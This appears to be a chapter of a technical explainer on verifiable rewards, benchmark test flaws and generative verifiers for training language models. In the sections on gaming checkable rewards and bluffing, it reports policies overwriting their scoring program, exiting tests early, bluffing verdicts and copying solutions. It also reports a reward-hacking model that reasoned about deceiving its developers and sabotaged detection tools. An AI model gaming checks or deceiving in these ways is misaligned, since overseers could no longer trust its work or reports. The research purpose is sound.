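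An audit by OpenAI shows that tests can reject correct code even in a benchmark that experts have reviewed. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports from Python projects. A model edits the code, and the grader runs the project's tests. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that o3 had trouble solving, but the flawed problems it found make up at least 16% of all 500.

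According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE bench Verified benchmark is contaminated*, 35.5% of the audited tasks relied on function names that the prompt didn't give, and 18.8% tested for unrelated features. In one task from the pylint project, the test tried to import a function named `get_annotation`, so a model that fixed the bug but gave the function a different name failed before the test checked its fix. In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the original developers had fixed three bugs at once. OpenAI explains that the tests covered all three, although the task described only one.

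OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built from larger changes, and then audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken and withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%, partly because some tests required the original class names.

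A model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score about 70%. The best models scored higher, so they must have passed some broken tasks, possibly by reproducing fixes they had seen. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

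Developers build training environments from the same material as these evaluation benchmarks. Microsoft AI's validation, which required the tests to fail an empty answer and pass the known fix, wouldn't catch the pylint problem, because the known fix uses the expected function name. A better check is to run several correct solutions written independently of the original, and to search the tests for names that the task never mentions. Replacing the tests with ones written by a language model can introduce new errors. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of such replacements were defective and rejected the known fix.

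### Proofs, formats and lengths

Formal verification covers every input, which no test suite can do. In a language such as Lean or Dafny, the developer supplies a precise statement, the policy writes a proof, and a program checks that each step follows. An accepted proof establishes the statement as written, which may not be what the developer meant.

Suppose a search function should return the position of a number in a list, or the length of the list if the number isn't there. A specification might require that the result lies between zero and the length of the list, and that any position below the length contains the number. A function that always returns the length satisfies both conditions without searching. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, rule out this function with a third condition, that no position before the result contains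 the number. Such specification mistakes are common even in published work. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five Lean benchmarks with 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove, although the auditors had mechanical proof for only 398.

Checks on format and length are just as rigid but cover far less. A word counter can confirm that a story has fewer than 200 words, but the count depends on how the programmer defined a word. "Six-foot" is one word if the program splits text only at spaces and two if it also splits at punctuation, so a story near the limit could pass one counter and fail the other. The prompt should state the rule, or the program should allow a small margin.

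Length can also interfere with other checks. When a rollout reaches the limit on generated tokens before writing its final answer, the checker finds no answer and returns 0, even if the reasoning was going well. Gupta and Joshi report that penalizing these rollouts adds noise to the reward. Leaving them out of the update helps when the token limit is low but not when it is high.

### How policies game checkable rewards

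A policy first finds a flaw in the checker by chance, most easily where the checker measures something simpler than the task. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models had to find a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only the labels they predicted. After RLVR, one model listed the labels on up to 74% of hard tasks instead of finding a rule.

Agents have more ways to cheat because they can act on the files and programs around them. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment in which the policy, a small model called Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that scored it. By the end, it was cheating in 99.9% of rollouts and solving 1.2% of problems. Policies in that setting often tried to cheat, failed and went back to the task before eventually succeeding. This happened most readily when honest rewards were scarce. A few early batches without cheating are therefore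 weak evidence that an environment is secure, particularly if the tasks are hard.

Learning to game the tests can also change how a model behaves outside coding. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They further trained a pretrained model on documents describing known tricks, such as making a Python program exit with a success code before any test has run. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Claude's training that they knew were vulnerable to such tricks.

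When the model learned to use the tricks, its scores on tests of other misbehavior rose sharply, although the training had not rewarded that behavior. When researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned about deceiving its developers in about half of its responses. When it worked as a coding agent on tools for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training on chat-style prompts improved its behavior in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Telling the model during training that the tricks were acceptable reduced the wider misbehavior by 75–90%, even though it kept using the tricks.

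The researchers taught the tricks in advance and selected tasks where the tricks would work, so these numbers aren't a measure of how often ordinary training has such effects. The results still show that a loophole in a test suite can do more harm than wasting some compute and producing poor code.

### Rewards that teach a model to bluff

A checker can be accurate in every verdict and still teach the policy to make claims it can't support. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to judge whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program could confirm. It could also answer "correct", which tests can't confirm, because a function that passes any number of them may still fail on another input. The reward was r for a counterexample that worked, 0 for one that didn't, and b for any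 answer of "correct", even when the function was buggy.

Suppose four of eight rollouts on a buggy function bluff and the other four attempt a counterexample, three of them successfully. With r and b both set to 1, the average reward is 0.875. Bottman and Oblomkov don't divide by the standard deviation, so each bluff and each successful attempt has an advantage of +0.125, and the failed attempt has −0.875. The advantages sum to +0.5 for the bluffs and −0.5 for the attempts, so the update favors bluffing even though the model found the bug in three of its four attempts. With r = 1.5, the sums become −0.25 for the bluffs and +0.25 for the attempts.

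If the model's attempts succeed with probability p, the rule is that the model should stay honest when pr/b is greater than 1. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions, covering logic puzzles, code and grade-school mathematics, and no run above 1 ended with the model mostly bluffing. Runs just above 1 often moved toward bluffing at first, because examples where "correct" was the right answer also made the model more likely to give that verdict.

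Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, because the model got better at making valid attempts before bluffing became dominant. On one set of logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs recovered and ended 68–85% honest. In four control runs, attempts earned random rewards with the same initial average, so getting better at them didn't increase the reward, and all four runs collapsed.

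The reward for the honest verdict can also be too high. When it was three times the threshold, two code models called about half of correct functions buggy. At twice the threshold, they judged correct functions about as well as before training. One of these models started with a success rate of 0.735, so if b is 1, its threshold is r = 1.36. A reward of 2.72 works well for it, and 4.08 is too high. Developers would need to measure their own model's success rate. Standard GRPO has a somewhat different threshold.

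The same calculation applies to rewards for admitting ignorance. Suppose a model is right on 70% of the questions it answers, and the reward for a right answer is 1. If the reward for "I don't know" is 0.8, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering an average question, so the model may stop answering questions it could have got right.

### Partial credit

Most automatic checkers return 1 or 0, so GRPO gets no training signal when every rollout fails. Ma and colleagues avoided this by basing the reward on the weighted share of proof obligations that the checker for Dafny programs could prove. The checker breaks a proof into these obligations, such as showing that a function's result has the required property, and reports which ones it couldn't prove.

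For example, suppose a task has four conditions on the result, weighted 1 as a category, and two conditions on how functions are called, weighted 0.5. A program that fails only one of the result conditions scores (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5 = 0.83. A complete proof scores 1 plus a bonus of 2, far more than a nearly complete one. A program that changes the specification loses 1 and can't get the bonus. A program that makes the checker assume something that should have been proved loses 3, so it scores lower than submitting nothing.

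On programs held out from training, the starting model wrote verified code for 66.1% of tasks. Training with a reward of 1 or 0 raised this rate to 71.0%, and training with the graded reward under otherwise identical settings raised it to 93.5%. Training the model to imitate reference proofs lowered the rate to 53.2%. In a separate test on real software projects, the share of issues resolved, as judged by the projects' own withheld tests, rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, so the policy had learned more than how to satisfy the proof checker.

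The comparison between 71.0% and 93.5% is strong evidence for partial credit in this setting, but proof checkers are unusually well suited to partial credit. Each obligation is a condition the program must satisfy, and Ma and colleagues fix the list before the policy starts, so the policy can't get credit by adding easy obligations. Passing some of the unit tests is often much weaker evidence of progress. In Lambert's Fibonacci example, a program that always returns 0 passes one of the three tests and would get a third of the reward. If the other seven rollouts in its group passed none, GRPO would give it an advantage of +2.65, the same as a correct program would get in its place.

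## Training a generative verifier

Developers who can't score rollouts with a program can train a language model to score them. The training still needs answers of known quality, and most of the systems below get at least some of these from mathematics, where an automatic checker can label solutions in bulk. GenRM, the generative verifier that Zhang and colleagues built in 2024, is the simplest design, and several later systems reuse parts of it.

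### From a yes-or-no token to an averaged score

In its direct version, GenRM reads a problem x, a solution y and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The score is the probability that it gives to "Yes" as the next token:

r(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, question)

GenRM learns by ordinary next-token prediction on examples that end in "Yes" for correct solutions and "No" for wrong ones, in equal numbers. The same network can therefore practise solving problems while it learns to judge them, and the full loss covers both:

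loss = loss on verification examples + λ × loss on correct solutions

Each term is the average of −log p(target text), and λ sets the weight of the solving practice. Zhang and colleagues used λ = 1/4 for grade-school mathematics and 1/3 for puzzles with strings of letters. Some solving practice improved the verifier on every task, but too much made it worse. Practice at written verification also improved the model's solutions.

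The direct version performed about as well as a discriminative model or slightly better. The larger gains came from having the verifier write out its reasoning v before the verdict, so that the score becomes p(Yes | x, y, v, question). Any one piece of reasoning may contain a mistake, so GenRM writes K of them independently and averages the results:

r(x, y) = (1/K) × Σ p(Yes | x, y, vᵢ, question)

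If three checks of one solution give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the solution's score is their average, 0.4. Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, but it takes into account the confidence of each check, which a count of verdicts would ignore. For example, checks of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 average 0.57 even though two of the three lean towards "No". A solution that scores 0.4 can still be selected in best-of-N if every other solution to the problem scores lower.

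### Making the training rationales

The verifier learns this kind of checking from examples, which researchers call rationales. Having people write them is very expensive. For grade-school problems, Zhang and colleagues used rationales written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had also produced the solutions.

A simple way to collect training data is to ask the model to verify solutions step by step and keep the rationales whose verdicts agree with the automatic checker. This filter is weak because there are only two possible verdicts, so even a nonsensical rationale reaches the right one half the time. Suppose 40 of 100 rationales are sound and the other 60 are guesses. The filter keeps the 40 and about 30 of the guesses, so about 43% of the training data would teach bad checking. The same kind of filter works much better on solutions to a problem like the sum of the primes, because a guess is rarely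 the correct answer, 77.

To get more sound rationales, Zhang and colleagues showed the model a reference solution while it wrote each one. The reference could be any model-written solution that reached the correct final answer. They prompted the model to use it to find erroneous steps, then applied the verdict filter. If the reference raised the number of sound rationales to 90 in 100, about 95 would pass the filter, and only about 5 of those would be guesses. Verifiers trained on these rationales did significantly better than those trained on rationales written without a reference.

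The verifier has no access to the reference solution during training or use. It learns to write an "expected answer" for each step itself, as it did when it recomputed the price of Tim's streaming bundle. It checks largely by solving the problem again, which suits mathematics better than fiction, where no step has an expected answer.

A second filter deals with errors in the checker's labels. Zhang and colleagues kept the rationales for a solution only if more than half of them agreed with the checker. For example, the checker marks the rollout that reaches 77 by adding the wrong numbers as correct, but most rationales identify the mistake, so the solution is removed from the training data. The filter also removes correct solutions that the checker rejected because of their format. The remaining data still contains flawed rationales. Using several rationales per solution worked better than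 using one, probably because the verifier is then less likely to learn the quirks of any single rationale.

No such repairs were necessary for the string puzzles, because a program can write a perfect rationale for an alphabetical list by comparing each word with the next.

### What GenRM achieved

| Test | What the verifier trained on | One answer | Best-of-N with GenRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
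| String puzzles with 5 or 6 words | Puzzles with 2 to 4 words | 5% | 45.3% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school problems | 73% | 93.4% |
| MATH-500 | Grade-school problems | 28% | 44.6% |
| Abstract algebra questions from the MMLU exam collection | Grade-school problems | 37.9% | 53.5% |

These are all best-of-N results, and Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy against their verifier. They named that as future work, along with training the verifier itself by reinforcement learning.

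The table also compares GenRM with using no verifier, which makes the gains look larger than the contribution of written reasoning. On abstract algebra, a discriminative verifier reached 50%, a gain of 12 points over no verifier, and GenRM added another 3.5. The percentages are now dated, but the transfer from grade-school problems to competition problems remains more relevant, because a verifier in reinforcement learning constantly has to judge answers unlike those it trained on.

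### A checkable reward for the verifier

A verifier trained to imitate rationales depends on their quality. Reinforcement learning removes the need for these rationales, because the verifier can write any reasoning and is rewarded only for its verdict. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) gives the simplest version. An automatic checker labels a solution 1 or 0, the model judges the same solution without seeing the label, and a rule rewards the model if its verdict matches the label. This is RLVR with judging as the task. The verifier is the policy, and its verdict is the short answer that a program can check.

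Open-ended prompts have no such labels, so researchers use groups of answers in which one is known to be the best. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, built 22,000 pairs of better and worse answers without human raters. For 5,000 competition problems, they paired a right solution with a wrong one. For 17,000 prompts from chatbot users, they had a language model alter the instruction slightly and answer the altered version, then used that answer as the worse one. For the story about a borrowed ladder, the worse answer might be a story about a man who buys a ladder.

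J1 judges each pair of answers in both orders and receives a consistency reward only if it picks the better answer both times. A judge that always prefers the first answer would get half the available reward if each order counted separately, but it gets nothing under this rule. A variant of J1 scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10. It is rewarded when the better answer in a pair gets the higher score, so it can learn to score individual answers without any reference scores.

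The training helped most on questions with right or wrong answers. It raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs with a verifiably correct answer, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on people's choices between chatbot answers. The 8-billion-parameter version improved by about four points on both. J1 also gained eight points on RewardBench, a mixed collection of chat, safety and reasoning pairs, but Whitehouse and colleagues had used that benchmark to choose which version to keep. The 70B model's small gain on human choices isn't surprising, because the training pairs teach a judge to notice when a story doesn't fit its prompt, and most readers choosing between two stories that both fit are choosing on other grounds.

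*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) tests directly what the written reasoning contributes. Its verifiers earn +1 for picking the right answer from a pair and −1 otherwise. They trained on about 420,000 pairs, many of which came from an automatic checker that sorted sampled solutions into right and wrong. For comparison, the researchers trained a second set of judges on the same data to answer immediately. Accuracy on RewardBench was:

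| Category | 7B, immediate | 7B, with reasoning | 32B, immediate | 32B, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Difficult chat | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |

Reasoning before the verdict helped a lot on problems that had to be worked out. On chat, it made little difference to the small model and lowered the large model's score by up to four points. A developer who wants a verifier for conversation should therefore also train a judge that gives its verdict immediately and compare the two, rather than assume that the extra computation helps.

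The same researchers also used their verifier as the reward for training a policy on questions without answer keys, and they report significant gains on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Because the verifier compares two answers at a time, fully ranking eight rollouts takes 28 comparisons. A knockout tournament takes seven but finds only the winner, which is enough for best-of-N.

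### DeepSeek-GRM

DeepSeek's April 2025 verifier can score any number of answers at once. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained it to write its own principles for each prompt, critique every answer against them, and then score each one from 1 to 10.

The verifier's reward is +1 if it scores the answer known to be best above all the others, and −1 otherwise. Suppose that people preferred the third of four stories. Scores of 6, 7, 9 and 8 earn +1, and scores of 6, 9, 9 and 8 earn −1. Scores of 1, 1, 9 and 1 also earn +1, because the reward doesn't depend on the order of the other three or the distances between them. This is harmless in best-of-N, which uses only the top-scoring answer, but GRPO would turn all four scores into advantages, including differences among the other three that the reward never tested.

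Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on its own judgments, keeping those that picked the right answer and dropping prompts that it always judged correctly. For prompts where the model rarely found the best answer, the researchers also sampled judgments with that answer named in the prompt. Critiques written with this hint sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. Naming the best answer probably helps less than GenRM's reference solutions because it tells the model which conclusion to defend without giving it anything to compare the steps with. *RM-R1* (2025) instead trains the verifier to imitate high-quality synthetic reasoning before reinforcement learning on preference data.

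The fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning contributed about equally. With neither, average benchmark accuracy was 66.1%. Fine-tuning on the critiques alone raised it to 68.8%, reinforcement learning without those critiques raised it to 68.7%, and the full recipe reached 69.9%. Removing the self-written principles from the full recipe lowered accuracy to 67.5%.

Liu and colleagues then sampled 32 judgments per prompt, with the answers in shuffled order, and added up the scores. A second model, which they had trained to recognize sound judgments, discarded the worse half. They also trained a discriminative reward model from the same base model, on all the data it could use:

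| Benchmark | Discriminative | DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 81.7% | 86.0% | 90.4% |
| RMB | 57.9% | 69.0% | 70.3% |
| PPE, human choices | 68.3% | 64.7% | 67.2% |
| PPE, correct answers | 66.7% | 59.8% | 63.2% |
| Average | 68.6% | 69.9% | 72.8% |

The generative verifier scored higher on average, and Liu and colleagues stress that its results were more even across domains. But the discriminative model scored higher, in a single pass, on both halves of PPE, a benchmark designed to predict how good a policy will be after training on a reward model's scores. This is a fairly strong reason not to assume that generative verifiers are better. Liu and colleagues also did not use their verifier to train a policy, leaving that for later work.

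### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Rewarding a verifier only for its final verdict leaves its reasoning unchecked. For example, GenRM checked a solution to a problem in which Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the task is to find the percentage of her time spent editing. The solution divided 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and answered 12%, when the right answer is 20%. GenRM caught this mistake and gave the solution a low score, but it also marked the previous step as incorrect and then recomputed the same total of 7.5 hours. A reward based only on the final "No" would reinforce the false criticism along with the correct one.

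Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for proofs in ordinary language, which no program can check. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The verifier lists the flaws it finds in a proof and predicts the score. If the mathematicians gave s and the verifier predicts s′, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, provided that its output follows the required format.

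With this reward alone, a verifier could give a flawed proof the correct score, justify it with an invented gap, and still receive the full reward of 1. The researchers therefore had mathematicians grade a set of the verifier's analyses and trained a meta-verifier on those grades to judge whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score with an entirely invented justification received 0.

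The average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores were as accurate as before. The meta-verifier's scores were also used as a reward in training, so part of the rise may reflect analyses that it scores highly but that aren't better. Accurate analyses are useful even if the predicted scores don't improve, because a policy can use them to repair its proofs.

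DeepSeek's team then trained a policy with the verifier's score as its reward, which GenRM and DeepSeek-GRM had not done. They also had the policy grade its own proofs, because it tended to label them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The proof's score contributes 76% of the reward. The other 24% depends on the accuracy of the self-assigned grade and on the meta-verifier's score for the self-analysis. A worthless proof that the policy rates as perfect receives 0, the same proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 0.24, and a perfect proof that the policy rates as perfect receives 1.

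As the policy improved, its errors became harder for mathematicians to find, and the team automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a new proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier writes several assessments, and the analysis counts only if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem survives, it gets 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to mathematicians.

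In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling. It works because confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. The team reports good agreement with experts in spot checks, but if an error appears in none of the analyses, the flawed proof will enter the data labelled as perfect.

The final model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the top human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't rest on the verifier's own grades. The results also depended on a very large search, which began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each and continued for up to 16 rounds. The scores don't separate the effect of training from that of the search. Still, this is among the best evidence that a learned verifier can train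 a policy where no answer key exists, in a field where experts agree unusually well about what is correct.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) extends this approach by training its verifier with GRPO and using a meta-verifier to reward each analysis for how well it matches the experts' findings about the proof. The verifier then checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight checks do. Averaging the checks, as GenRM does, would work poorly for subtle errors. If a single check finds a flaw 30% of the time, the average will usually still favour acceptance, whereas at least one of eight independent checks will find the flaw 94% of the time. Requiring all eight checks to accept also increases false negatives. If each check wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time, eight checks reject 34% of sound proofs. On a held-out set, the complete system scored 82.1 on a version of F1, which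 is lowered by both false acceptances and false rejections, and substantially outperformed GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting.

A yes-or-no reward also gives a policy little to learn from, because in many groups every response gets the same reward and the group provides no training signal. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) criticizes existing generative verifiers for this and trains one to break its judgment into finer parts that add up to a continuous score.

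### Whether to spend compute on solving or on checking

On MATH-500, GenRM matched a discriminative verifier's best-of-32 result with only five solutions per problem, or 6.4 times fewer. That comparison doesn't count the checks GenRM also generated, which at the default setting were 32 for each solution, or 160 per problem.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, put the checks on the bill. If a check is r times as long as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each cost

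C = S × (1 + rV)

measured in solutions. Their fine-tuned verifier had r = 2, so eight solutions with 32 checks each cost as much as 520 solutions without any. The rival method is self-consistency, which samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer, with no verifier.

Self-consistency did better than the verifier at small compute budgets. On competition problems with Llama 3.1 8B, the verifier needed eight times as much compute to match it. Self-consistency stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and the verifier then did better, but it took 128 times the compute to beat the best self-consistency result by 3.8%. The pattern was the same for Qwen models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama and the reasoning model QwQ-32B, though with QwQ-32B the verifier needed four times the compute to match self-consistency.

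Some of the gains are too small to mean much. The reported 2.5% improvement on the science test amounts to fewer than two of its 64 questions. The advantage on hard problems is more convincing. On the hardest level of the competition set, the verifier improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms, and on the even harder AIME problems it almost doubled the success rate, using 256 times the computation. A good verifier can pick out a rare correct solution even when most solutions share the same wrong answer, which would make voting fail.

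The balance also depends on the verifier's quality. A fine-tuned verifier needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute that a prompted model of the same kind needed to reach the same result. For those who do use a verifier, Singhi and colleagues fitted the best way to divide a compute budget C. They found that the number of solutions should grow as C^0.57 and the number of checks per solution as C^0.39, so ten times the budget means about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

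This dispute concerns tasks where a program can count matching answers, for example when eight rollouts all answer 77. Majority voting doesn't work for open-ended tasks, such as writing a story about a ladder, because no two rollouts will be the same. For those tasks, the choice is which kind of verifier to use and how many checks to run.

### One model that solves and verifies

Checking takes much less compute if the policy does it with a single token. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) point out that GRPO and similar algorithms dropped PPO's critic, which could have served as a verifier after training. RLVR produces thousands of solutions with correctness labels but uses each one only to update the policy. Their method, RL-V, also uses these solutions to train the model as a verifier. On each batch, the model learns to solve problems by reinforcement learning,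 and learns by ordinary next-token prediction to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct. If a batch has more wrong solutions than right ones, RL-V repeats the right ones until the two are balanced.

RL-V's verifier writes no reasoning, so checking a solution takes little more compute than reading it. After training, the model samples many solutions, scores them all and usually picks the final answer by weighted voting, which adds up the scores of solutions that give the same answer. If three solutions give 77 with scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, their total of 1.0 beats a single solution that gives 75 with a score of 0.9, which best-of-N would have chosen.

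Sareen and colleagues report that RL-V reaches the same accuracy with 8 to 32 times fewer samples than the base method, in which the policy judges its own solutions without being trained to do so. Their headline gain of over 20% on competition mathematics is harder to interpret. When both methods drew 512 samples on MATH-500, RL-V scored 4% higher. On physics questions outside its training data, it scored over 10% higher. The experiments used Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and most of the results come from the smaller ones.

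Joint training can also damage the policy. With GRPO, increasing the weight on verification raised the verifier's accuracy from about 50%, which is guessing, to about 80%, but the share of problems the model solved in one attempt fell from about 54% to 35%. With leave-one-out PPO, a related algorithm that compares each rollout with the average of the others, the verifier improved just as much, and the model solved the most problems at a moderate weight. Anyone who trains one model for both jobs should therefore track its solving and verification accuracy separately.

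## Grading free-form answers against a reference answer

An exam question in medicine, economics or education often has one correct answer and many correct ways to word it. A program that compares strings can reject a correct answer because it is worded differently from the reference. But unlike a short story, such a question does have a reference answer, so a verifier can compare each rollout with it instead of judging the rollout from scratch.

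### Why string matching fails

*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of a physics question about the work done in pushing a 1 kg box one meter across a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.5. The reference answer is "4.9 J" and the model answered "4.9 N·m". A rule-based checker rejected the answer, although a joule is one newton meter. A programmer could add a rule that treats the two units as equal, but that rule would be wrong for a question about torque, which engineers state in newton meters and not in joules. Whether the two answers match depends on the question, which the checker does not use.

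A reference-based verifier is a language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. In the box example, it can recognize that the question asks for work, convert the unit and accept the answer. The verifier doesn't have to solve the problem, so a small model can often grade answers to questions that it couldn't answer itself.

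Giving partial credit for shared words doesn't fix string matching. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* using Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If the reference answer is "4.9 J", the correct response "The work done is 4.9 J" shares two of six words and scores 0.33, the same as the wrong answer "5.9 J", which shares one of three. On school mathematics, a policy trained on this reward got 41.7% right, compared with 57.2% for one trained with a plain string match and 43.4% before training.

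Su and colleagues also estimated that only 60.3% of their mathematics exam questions had a single numerical answer that rules could verify. Across a wider range of college subjects, the share was 45.4%.

### How well judges agree when they have a reference

For those college subjects, Su and colleagues used ExamQA, a Chinese collection of 638,000 exam questions with expert-written answers in at least 48 subjects. The questions were multiple choice, so the researchers removed the options and asked for the answer in words. They used two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, to judge whether a policy's answers matched the references.

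Su and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In the version of their paper published at a 2026 conference, they report a kappa between the two models above 0.87 for the college questions and above 0.85 for school mathematics. Both models also agreed strongly with people on 500 answers. Suzuki's talk on the paper, *SNLP2026* (2026), gives a kappa of 0.857 between Qwen and the human graders. Having Qwen vote several times on each answer barely changed the agreement, so Su and colleagues used one judgment per answer.

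These values are high, but they leave room for errors that matter in training. Suppose each judge accepts 20% of the answers. They would agree on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.87 means that they agree on about 96%. The other 4% is split evenly between answers that only the first judge accepts and answers that only the second accepts, so each judge rejects about one in ten of the answers that the other accepts.

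The references were also short, about four words for the college questions and 30–50 for the mathematics. Su and colleagues leave open whether judges would agree as closely with longer references, such as full proofs. Essays would be even harder to grade this way, since a good essay can differ from the reference in content as well as wording.

### Using the verifier's confidence as the reward

Su and colleagues' verifier writes no reasoning. It reads the question, the reference and the last line of the rollout, and outputs 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. A binary reward uses that verdict directly. A soft reward uses the probabilities behind it:

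reward = p(1) / (p(0) + p(1))

If the verifier assigns "1" a probability of 0.63 and "0" a probability of 0.27, the binary reward is probably 1 and the soft reward is 0.63/0.90 = 0.70. The soft reward increases with the probability of "1" relative to "0", so a group of rollouts with identical verdicts can still produce a training signal.

Running a 72-billion-parameter judge on every rollout takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a smaller one. They ran reinforcement learning on 40,000 questions with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, kept all 160,000 answers with its verdicts, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce the verdicts. The answers came from a policy in training, so they varied in quality and format, much like the answers the small verifier would later grade.

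They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each kind of reward and tested it on 6,000 ExamQA questions. REINFORCE, the simplest of the three algorithms in the table, weights each update by the reward itself. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

| Reward | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based match | 24.2% | 26.3% | 22.6% |
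| Qwen2.5-72B, binary | 26.6% | 28.4% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, soft | 30.3% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
| Trained 7B verifier, binary | 27.3% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| Trained 7B verifier, soft | 31.2% | 30.0% | 30.3% |

The policy scored 15.0% before training, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 22.6% when it answered the questions itself. Soft rewards beat binary ones by 1.5 to 5.3 points in every pair in the table, but other results in the 2025 preprint weaken the case for them. With a fourth algorithm, REINFORCE++, soft rewards from Qwen2.5-72B gave a worse policy than binary ones (28.8% against 30.3%), and soft rewards from the small verifier made no difference. On mathematics, the two kinds of reward performed about equally. This is consistent with Suzuki's finding that only about 9.8% of the soft rewards on a mathematics dataset fell between 0.1 and 0.9.

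Soft rewards also depend on how well the verifier's confidence tracks correctness. When the researchers used soft rewards from a 7-billion-parameter verifier without the extra training, the policy trained with REINFORCE scored 10.9%, lower than before training, and the one trained with RLOO scored 0.3%. They explain that small models can give correct answers very low probabilities even when their verdicts are right. With the same verifier, the policy trained with GRPO scored 27.1%, perhaps because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

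Another problem with all of these scores is that Qwen2.5-72B graded the test and had also trained the small verifier. The scores would overstate the quality of a policy that had learned to write answers this family of models rates highly. Outside benchmarks give a fairer comparison. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, the policy trained with the small verifier averaged 34.0% and the one trained with rules averaged 31.7%. On five mathematics benchmarks, the averages were 50.6% and 49.6%. The small verifier's advantage was one to two points on these benchmarks, compared with four to eight on the test.

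### More data can make a rule-based reward worse

One might hope that a large enough dataset would make up for a checker's false negatives. Su and colleagues tested this by training on 20,000 to 100,000 questions with each kind of reward:

| Training questions | College subjects, rules | College subjects, verifier | Mathematics, rules | Mathematics, verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 26.2% | 30.8% | 58.2% | 63.4% |
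| 60,000 | 20.1% | 33.3% | 63.1% | 63.6% |
| 100,000 | 16.9% | 35.0% | 51.7% | 65.0% |

With rule-based grading, accuracy on the college subjects fell almost back to the untrained model's 15.0%. Accuracy on mathematics rose at first and then fell too. Su and colleagues attribute this to the rigidity of rules but don't isolate the mechanism. One plausible explanation is that the false negatives are systematic, so their effects accumulate over longer training instead of averaging out, and push the model further away from correct answers.

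The mathematics references in this dataset often contained explanations or answers to several sub-questions, which made them very poorly suited to string comparison. The decline is good evidence against matching strings in free text, but it provides little evidence about a checker that compares two numbers.

### General-Reasoner

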